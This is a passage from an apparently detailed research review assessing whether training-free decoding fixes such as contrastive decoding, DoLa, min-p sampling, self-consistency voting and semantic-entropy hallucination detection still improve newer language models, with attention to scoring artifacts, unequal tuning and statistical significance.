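Greedy decoding was best on every model. The constraint alone closed about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on LLaVA, and over 90% of it on the two newer models. VCD and SID include the same constraint, so on the newer models the contrast cancelled most of the constraint's benefit. SID's advantage over plain sampling shrank from 5.6 points on LLaVA to 1.6 and 0.3 on the newer models.

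Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast's adjustments with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 51.4% of captions contained hallucinations with noise matched to VCD's adjustments, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the actual method. Random noise can't correct anything, so any remaining gain must come from the constraint.

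Their token counts are less convincing. With all three methods, the contrast raised the scores of most hallucinated objects that appeared in the captions. But raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear, so these words are a biased sample. When they counted all ten leading candidates at each step, SID on LLaVA worked as intended, raising the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowering those of 61% of the hallucinated ones. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, however, the scores of real and hallucinated objects mostly moved in the same direction.

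### Evidence in favour of contrast

Of the three methods, SID has the best evidence that its gains come from the claimed mechanism. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), which introduced SID, tested all three without the constraint. VCD and ICD did slightly worse than plain sampling on captions, but SID still cut the share of captions with hallucinations from 51.3% to 46.5%, which is most of the improvement it achieved with the constraint. The noise experiment doesn't explain this result, because noise without the constraint should make captions worse.

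Reduced randomness might explain SID's gains. If the amateur's logits are half the expert's, the contrast at β = 1 gives 2 × expert − 0.5 × expert, or 1.5 times the expert's logits, which is the same as sampling from the expert at a temperature of 0.67. A weak amateur can therefore make sampling more like greedy decoding, even without a constraint. Comparing SID with sampling at several lower temperatures would show whether it does more than reduce randomness.

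Papers on newer methods report larger gains. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) applies the contrast only at steps where the model's preferred token fluctuates between layers. On Qwen3-VL, this cut the share of captions with hallucinations from 21.6% to 4.4%, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 46.8% to 39.4%. That may be a good trade, but some of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects. In the same test, VCD lowered hallucinations on Qwen3-VL to 9.2% with a smaller loss of real objects, a much better result than Bendre and colleagues got on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-v1.5, however, the share of real objects mentioned fell from 61.9% to 26.5%.

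Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoPS* that earlier methods become less effective as a caption gets longer, because the model relies more on its own text and less on the image. Removing the image then changes its predictions less, so the contrast has little to subtract when hallucinations are most common. Their method also removes important words from the amateur's input. They report a 20% improvement on CHAIR and gains on six benchmarks with three model families. However, if hallucinations cluster at the end of captions, stopping earlier would also remove many of them, so methods like these need a comparison with captions of equal length.

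The critique of image methods doesn't automatically apply to text. O'Brien and Lewis had already shown that the constraint alone couldn't explain LLaMA's gain on arithmetic problems. A much smaller amateur model also lacks abilities that the expert has, so more remains after the subtraction. The image studies are also limited, because the internal analysis covers one 7-billion-parameter model and neither critique tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

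### How scoring inflated DoLa's result

A fix can also appear to work because of how researchers compute the score. The clearest case is DoLa's large gain on TruthfulQA's MC2, which measures the share of probability a model gives to the true answers.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which programs compute by adding logarithms. The plausibility constraint gives removed tokens a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a single removed token makes the whole answer's total minus infinity. To avoid this, Chuang and colleagues gave removed tokens a score of −1000 instead.

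Substituting −1000 for minus infinity noticeably changes MC2 only when every answer contains a removed token, because a penalty of 1000 already multiplies an answer's probability by about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Suppose a question has one true answer with a probability of 2% and one false answer with 6%, so MC2 is 25%. With either penalty, MC2 rises to 100% if the constraint removes a token from only the false answer, and drops to zero if it removes one from only the true answer. When every answer contains a removed token, minus infinity would leave zero divided by zero, while −1000 gives nearly all the credit to the answers with the fewest removed tokens.

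Such cases are probably common, since the reference answers are fixed texts that often contain words the model would be unlikely to choose. MC2 then depends mainly on how many unlikely tokens each answer contains, and a small change in one probability can move a question's score from 0% to 100%. This could raise or lower the average, and no one seems to have published a measurement of the effect.

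Another scoring choice accounts for half of LLaMA-7B's 23-point gain in MC2. For this test only, Chuang and colleagues skipped the final conversion of scores into probabilities, because doing so gave better results. With the conversion, MC2 is 52.2 instead of 63.8, while MC1 hardly changes.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that the difference arises because unconverted scores favor longer answers, which helps on questions where the longest answer is true. They confirmed this with their own sham method, which added a constant to the model's ordinary logits without contrasting layers. It also raised the model's TruthfulQA scores when they skipped the conversion.

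With correct scoring, DoLa still raised MC2 by 11 points on LLaMA-7B and 15 on Pythia-6.9B, both early models. It gained one point on Llama 2 7B and nothing on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 70B or Llama 3 70B. It lost 7 points on Qwen2 7B and 17 on Qwen2 72B. The 70B results are evidence against the gain returning in larger models, a possibility that tests on smaller models had left open. The models appear to be base models. If so, post-training does not explain why most of DoLa's MC2 gain had disappeared by Llama 2.

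### Unequal tuning and the dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling amounts to using the plausibility constraint on its own. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other sampling methods, and a leading machine-learning conference selected the paper for an oral presentation. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the data and concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim of better and more varied text.

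One of their objections is that min-p was tuned more than the methods it was compared with. In a comparison judged by a language model, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p sampling, and about ten times as many as for sampling with temperature alone. Trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings are all equally good. If ten settings have the same true accuracy and each measurement has an independent error of one point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average. A related problem appears in Shi and colleagues' Llama 2 results, where contrastive decoding lost much of its lead when it had to use one setting for every task.

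Schaeffer and colleagues tested each method on GSM8K with the same number of settings. They used base and instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters at 31 temperatures, and min-p did about as well as the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompts were formatted wrongly for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p beat the other methods on 2 of 12 models.

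Selective reporting also favoured min-p, though only slightly. For one comparison, the paper gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07%). Using the higher figure for both reduces min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the human ratings to see whether min-p beat another method, and five were significant at the 5% level. But 12 independent tests of a method with no advantage have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and only one result passed. The correction is strict, and five significant results are more than chance alone would usually produce, so min-p may still have a small advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, but every method produces worse text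 at those temperatures.

### How large a gain has to be

On a test with few questions, a fix can easily appear to help by luck. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 50% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, this is about 3.6 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 5 points, so a fix would need to raise the score by about 10 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

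Comparing the two methods question by question is more sensitive. Suppose a fix corrects 14 of 200 answers and spoils 4, a net gain of 5 points. A paired test ignores the questions that both methods got right or both got wrong, since they don't help show which method is better. If the fix made no difference, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. If the fix had instead corrected 40 answers and spoiled 30, the gain would still be 5 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

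Deciding whether a gain persists is harder still, because it means comparing two gains. In the 14-to-4 example, the paired standard error is 2.1 points. If the gains on an old and a new model each have that standard error, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall in the gain from 5 points to 2 could easily be chance.

### Controls for a convincing test

Each rival explanation suggests a comparison that would expose it.

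| Comparison or measurement | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, and sampling at several temperatures | Less randomness |
| The plausibility constraint without the contrast | Removal of unlikely tokens |
| A constant, or random noise, in place of the contrast | A general bias towards one answer, or any disturbance of that size |
| Equal numbers of settings, chosen on separate questions | More tuning |
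| Correct content lost, length of output and refusals | Saying less, or answering more often |
| Numbers of answers corrected and spoiled, over repeated runs | Chance |

Most of these controls take little work compared with developing the method. The noise and constraint controls need less computation than the method itself because they don't use the amateur's predictions, although matching the noise requires measuring the contrast first. Researchers studying persistence need to run the controls on the older model as well as the newer one. If VCD's gain disappears on a new model, the contrast may have stopped working, or the new model may no longer say "No" too often. If a sham fix also loses its gain, that would suggest the second explanation.

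## Does voting over many answers still help?

Self-consistency needs neither logits nor intermediate layers, so researchers have tested it on much stronger models than they could use for contrastive decoding or DoLa. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They showed the model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions to each question and took a vote over the final answers. Solutions with the same final answer count as agreeing, even if their reasoning differs. The method therefore suits questions whose answers a program can match, such as a number or an option letter, and doesn't apply directly to essays or biographies.

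### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A vote over five attempts is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is right 68% of the time if *p* is 60%, but only 32% if *p* is 40%. More votes widen this gap, because they make the model's most common answer more likely to win.

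With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any other. The last row below is for a model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, with ties broken at random.

| How the model answers | One answer | Vote over 5 | Vote over 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 68% | 90% |
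| Right 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| Right 40%, six wrong answers 10% each | 40% | 60% | 99% |

The models in the last two rows are equally accurate on a single attempt, but voting makes one far less accurate and the other almost perfect. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that language models usually resemble the last row, with their mistakes scattered over different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar example of a model that is right 30% of the time. It also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but the second row shows that this is not true of every question.

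### Gains by model size in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems. The table compares greedy decoding with a vote over 40 answers.

| Model | GSM8K | Share of headroom | MultiArith | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 3% | 10.7 → 15.0 | 5% |
| LaMDA, 137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 13% | 51.8 → 75.7 | 50% |
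| GPT-3, 175B, older version | 14.6 → 23.4 | 10% | 59.5 → 82.7 | 57% |
| GPT-3, 175B, newer version | 60.1 → 78.0 | 45% | 96.2 → 100.0 | 100% |
| PaLM, 540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 41% | 94.7 → 99.3 | 87% |

On GSM8K, the gain from voting grew from 3 points on the smallest model to 18 on the largest. On MultiArith, it rose to 24 points and then fell to about 4 as the models made fewer errors, although voting removed a growing share of the errors that were left. Whether voting seemed to help more or less as models scaled could therefore depend on the difficulty of the test.

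These models differed in more than size. The two versions of GPT-3 have the same number of parameters, but voting raised the newer one's score by twice as many points. Comparing models within the LaMDA family isolates size better. Voting helped at every size in that family, but it helped the smaller models less, which Wang and colleagues attributed to their weak arithmetic.

Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten answers. Wang and colleagues also suggested training models on the answers that won the vote, so that a single run would be enough.

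Greedy decoding is a stricter baseline than the single sampled answer that most later studies use. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one sample. Gains measured against one sample may therefore look larger than those Wang and colleagues measured against greedy decoding, even if the vote is no better.

### Strong models on easy tests

Voting has much less to correct when a model is nearly always right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where a single answer was right 98% of the time. Voting over three answers raised accuracy to 99.2%, and voting over fifteen raised it to 99.6% but used about fifteen times as many tokens as a single answer. Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful and should be reserved for problems a model can't solve reliably in one attempt.

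The compute argument against voting is strong, particularly after the third answer. The first two extra answers added 1.2 points, and the next twelve added 0.4. But the full 1.6-point gain removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, a larger share than the 41% that voting removed for PaLM on GSM8K. The gain amounts to eight problems at most, so neither the 1.6 points nor the four-fifths is precise.

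Loo also claims that extra answers can harm a model that is already good. On MATH-500, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite peaked at about ten answers and declined slightly after fifteen. Loo suggests that occasional wrong solutions contaminate the pool. That can't happen in a plain vote on easy problems, where a few wrong answers lose to a large majority. But instead of counting votes, Loo had a second model read all the solutions and pick the most consistent answer, and that model may have done worse with more text to read. The decline could also be due to chance, since Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions. With 250 questions, its gain of 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, is a difference of one question.

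A larger test used 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) drew five answers per question from each of eight reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the two smallest to imitate its much larger R1. The table also includes each model's score from a separate experiment with one answer per question.

| Model | One answer, separate run | First of five | Vote over five | All five agree |
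|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 95% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 93% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 89% |
| R1 imitation, 8B | 63.2 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 45% |
| R1 imitation, 7B | 56.7 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 35% |

Voting scored 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than the first of the five answers on the five strongest models, and 4 to 5 points higher on the two small ones. But for four of the five strongest models, the vote was at most 0.2 points better than the single answer from the separate run. Ku doesn't explain why the first answers scored lower than that run. The small models improved over both baselines.

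Ku argues that strong models' errors are deterministic. When these models miss a question, they usually give the same wrong answer all five times, so voting can't correct it. This can't be true of most of GPT-5's initial errors, because voting corrected 18 of about 28, but it may be true of the rest.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi tested directly whether reasoning makes a model repeat its errors. The test covered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning mode on and off, and four models from two other families. Each of the eight set-ups answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 answers.

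For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, are the same. If *n* answers are wrong and *n_a* of them give the particular answer *a*, this is the sum over all wrong answers of

n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose four of six wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15" and "20". The probability is then (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. The table shows the average for the Qwen3 models. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

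| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be one in 1,024. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because all ten come from two models in one family, and only six of the ten differences are statistically clear on their own. Each comparison used the same weights with reasoning on and off, so differences in size or training can't be the cause.

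Reasoning still increased the overlap when Althoubi repeated the analysis on only the problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. This held in all nine comparisons with enough problems to test. The check was needed because a model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and those errors may be on a different kind of problem, which could have explained the increase.

Voting should work less well when errors coincide, yet on MATH-500 it captured about a quarter of the headroom for both the reasoning set-ups and the others. Althoubi attributes this to an offsetting effect. With reasoning, the remaining errors are harder to outvote, but there are fewer problems on which most attempts fail. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%.

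The close match between the two groups is partly luck, since individual set-ups captured from 17% to 32% of their headroom. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning set-ups captured more of it (16% against 9%) and gained slightly more points (3.9 against 3.7). On AIME, the reasoning set-ups gained 9.2 points and the others 4.7. Voting may still work less well with reasoning when some attempts are right but most are wrong. On those problems, it produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning set-ups and 14.4% for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

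The gain from voting shrank most when measured per token. The Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off. Over all five benchmarks, voting raised their accuracy by 2.8 points with reasoning and 4.6 without it. That is about 0.06 points per thousand extra tokens with reasoning and 0.47 without, a sevenfold drop. Turning on reasoning was also a better use of computation than voting. A single answer with reasoning took just over half as many tokens as eight answers without it, and was 10 to 15 points more accurate than a single answer without it.

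### Harder problems and more votes

The best evidence that voting still helps comes from problems that reasoning models often get wrong. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 4,096 solutions per problem with each model and repeatedly drew sets of 512. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with the accuracy of a plain vote over 512 answers, on two competitions of 30 problems each.

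| Model | AIME 2025 | Share of headroom | HMMT 2025 | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 76.9 → 82.3 | 23% | 58.1 → 69.6 | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 → 80.1 | 30% | 51.9 → 63.3 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 → 97.0 | 63% | 78.9 → 92.9 | 66% |

GPT-OSS-120B gained 14 points from voting on HMMT, not far below PaLM's 18 on GSM8K, and closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score. The scores are averages over 64 draws, so they depend little on lucky samples, but 14 points is only about four problems. The two smaller models also gained 9.7 and 3.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, so the benefit isn't confined to mathematics.

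GPT-OSS-120B used about 14 million tokens per HMMT problem to generate the 512 solutions. Each extra answer added an average of 0.03 points, compared with 0.46 points for each of PaLM's 39 extra answers.

Fu and colleagues show that much of this computation is unnecessary. Their method abandons a solution when the model's confidence falls too low, and stops sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the confidence-weighted vote. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-120B, a cautious version used 32% fewer tokens than the full vote and scored about the same. A stricter version used 76% fewer tokens and scored 0.8 points lower.

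### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving confident answers more weight has rarely improved accuracy. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's solutions by its probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. The model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so the weights had little effect.

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes, based on signals such as token probabilities, answer length and hedging words like "maybe". Each was compared with a plain vote across eight set-ups and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

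The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, so these tests had little chance of detecting a small benefit. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which may be a slight advantage. But a signal's effect can reverse within the same model. When Althoubi fitted the best combination of signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer token counted for an answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This may be because a long chain of thought commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer token, so the probability reflects how firmly the model is committed, not whether the answer is correct.

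Discarding doubtful solutions is a stronger measure than giving them less weight, and Althoubi didn't test it. Fu and colleagues tested a version that kept only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence near the end. This raised DeepSeek 8B from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, but lowered Qwen3-32B from 63.3% to 62.9% and GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. On AIME, it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9%, a difference of less than one problem. Because the effect varies so much between models, the filter needs testing on each new one.

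The filter also needs many samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared similar filters with a plain vote over 128 solutions and found only marginal changes, except when the filters kept only the top tenth. That left too few votes, about 13 compared with about 51 in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

### When voting hurts most problems but not the average

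Voting can make a model worse on most of a test's questions without lowering its average score. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from two small models without a reasoning mode. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

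A test of ten questions shows how both can be true. On six of them, the model gives the right answer 25% of the time but gives one wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the right answer 45% of the time, more often than any single wrong answer.

| Questions | One answer | Large vote | Change for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a more common wrong answer | 25% | near 0% | −25 points |
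| Four with the right answer most common | 45% | near 100% | +55 points |
| Average of all ten | 33% | 40% | +7 points |

Voting lowers scores on 60% of these questions, but the average rises because the gains are more than twice as large as the losses. Bahuguna's data show the same pattern. For Qwen, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 66. For Llama, the largest loss was 46 points and the largest gain was 70.

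The high rates of harm mostly reflect how weak these models are on this test. With 36.9% accuracy, the vote is wrong on 63.1% of questions, and a single answer would occasionally have been right on nearly all of those. A model whose vote was right on 98% of questions could hardly be harmed on more than about 2% of them. Llama's single-answer score of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

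Voting raised the average score slightly or not at all, and the average is the relevant measure for someone who asks each question once and wants the highest expected score. On the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside to confirm the results, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting, while Llama gained about 5 points. The harm to individual questions matters more to someone who can recognise a correct answer, because voting may discard a correct answer that appeared among varied ones. It also matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of truth, since the model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

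Voting helps on only some questions. If the best number of votes for each question were known in advance, Qwen would have scored 48.6%, although that figure is several points too high because Bahuguna chose the number of votes and scored the results on the same samples. A practical rule achieved none of this gain. It sampled eight answers, stopped if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8%, within a tenth of a point of always using 64, but needed 37% fewer samples.

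Bahuguna couldn't extend the experiment to reasoning models. The hosting service didn't offer one of the three candidates, and the other two often ran past the affordable token limit before answering. Althoubi's results suggest that voting would reduce accuracy on fewer questions with such models. When reasoning was turned on in Qwen3-8B, the share of GPQA-Diamond questions on which most attempts fail dropped from 47.0% to 33.9%.

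### Overriding the vote

If the right answer is among the samples but isn't the most common, a better way of choosing could recover it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens with three open-weight reasoning models and 150 competition problems. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the 16 would leave more than half of the vote's errors uncorrected.

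Ma and Zhang then generated eight new responses and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. They tried three sources for the new responses and counted how often this corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right one with a wrong one.

More reasoning from the same model changed almost nothing. It usually confirmed the vote, and when the vote was wrong, the new responses rarely agreed on any answer.

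Voting did better when the model wrote programs to solve the problem and the researchers ran them. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. Running the code gives a result that the model didn't compute itself, which may be why it catches errors that more reasoning doesn't.

A stronger model could also correct up to 9 of a weaker model's answers per 100 cases, but this was no better than using the stronger model alone. Pairing the weakest model with either of the others did worse than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers, even though the pair had 16 more answers to draw on.

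A model can also read its own attempts before choosing a final answer. In *HeavySkill* (2026), models consistently beat a plain vote when they reviewed several parallel solutions and reasoned about them. They sometimes found the correct answer even when fewer than half of the 16 attempts had reached it. When more than half had, the final answer was correct over 98% of the time. Unlike a vote, this method uses the content of the solutions, so the model can notice a mistake in a popular one or produce an answer that none of the attempts reached.

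### Parallel sampling in products

Leading laboratories now sell systems that make several parallel attempts at a request, though they seldom call this voting. Google's Deep Think mode generates several ideas at once, then evaluates and combines them. The Decoder, a technology news site, compares this to self-consistency but notes that Google also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the parallel attempts. Deep Think therefore resembles a training-free fix but depends on training.

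On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary reasoning. The two systems use different versions of the model, and Deep Think also has the extra training, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from parallel attempts.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-5.6, a 2026 model whose "ultra" setting coordinates four agents in parallel by default, according to release notes reposted by Tabbit. OpenAI recommends the setting for difficult tasks and compares it with a single agent on web research, computer security and command-line work. Unlike independent voters, agents can divide up the work in tasks like these. A comparison with a vote over four separate attempts would show how much the coordination adds.

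For research mathematics, Google DeepMind (2026) replaced voting with checking. Its Aletheia agent, built on Deep Think, generates a candidate solution and passes it to a verifier, which accepts it, sends it back for small repairs or has the agent start again. Checking suits research problems better than voting because two correct proofs rarely have identical text, so a program can't easily match them. Aletheia can also report that it found no solution, whereas a plain vote returns the most common answer even when every attempt is wrong.

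## Can agreement between answers still expose a hallucination?

The samples used for voting can also indicate which answers to distrust, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. A detector based on this idea lets people withhold or check doubtful answers, though it doesn't correct them. It works only if false answers vary from sample to sample.

### From samples to a warning

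In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used GPT-3 to write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. About 73% of the sentences contained errors. For each passage, they sampled 20 alternative versions and asked ChatGPT whether each one supported each sentence of the original. Sentences with little support got a high score. A passage's average score correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of its inaccuracy, compared with at most 0.58 for scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities. The method needs only text, so it also works on models whose logits aren't available.

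*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The simplest version then computes entropy from the share of samples in each group.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where a little-known novelist was born, and it answers Leeds five times, Bradford three times and York twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 2.30. Now suppose we ask which human-made structure is visible from the Moon, and all ten answers repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is. The entropy is zero because the answers all mean the same thing, just as it would be if all ten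 gave the same correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They don't claim to catch the second kind of error. They measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the image tests. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

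### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this method misses. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 sampled answers to the same question. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They then tested several detectors separately on equal numbers of each kind. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

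| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's fall to chance level follows largely from its definition. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 when ties count as half. The eight values that Tan and colleagues measured range from 0.36 to 0.54, presumably because the detector used ten samples instead of 15 and the grouping is imperfect. The other detectors' losses are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Even a classifier with access to the hidden states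 did worse at telling repeated errors from correct answers than it did with other errors.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell markedly with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The self-consistent errors may not be the same ones at every size, because a larger model may correct some of them while repeating a single wrong answer to questions where a smaller model's answers varied. The study sampled answers at a fairly low temperature, 0.5, which makes agreement more likely.

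Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues took questions that instruction-tuned models had got wrong with high confidence and sampled ten new answers to each. The same false name came back for 68.4% of the errors. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. That is hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' results, which also came from tuned models. The 0.51 may apply only to confident errors, since those are the ones Huang and colleagues resampled.

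### Agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. For each question, Ding measured the share of 50 sampled answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

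The full GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on both benchmarks. At least four-fifths of its samples agreed on 77% of GPQA-Diamond questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Overall accuracy was similar (48% for the full model and 52% for mini), so the full model's answers were more uniform without being more accurate. Agreement still carried some information, since Ding's figures imply that the majority answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time when fewer than four-fifths of GPT-4.1's samples agreed.

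Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from the position of the options. In a separate test on 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options and sampled again. Mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the margins of error overlap. Mini settled on the same option, wherever it appeared, for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, but that can't easily explain the drop in accuracy, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order. Accuracy may have dropped by chance, or because the models had seen the questions in their published order.

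The course data have other weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than mini's (89% against 82% on average), but the difference in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither GPT-4.1 model is a reasoning model, but Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often suggests that reasoning models won't avoid the problem.

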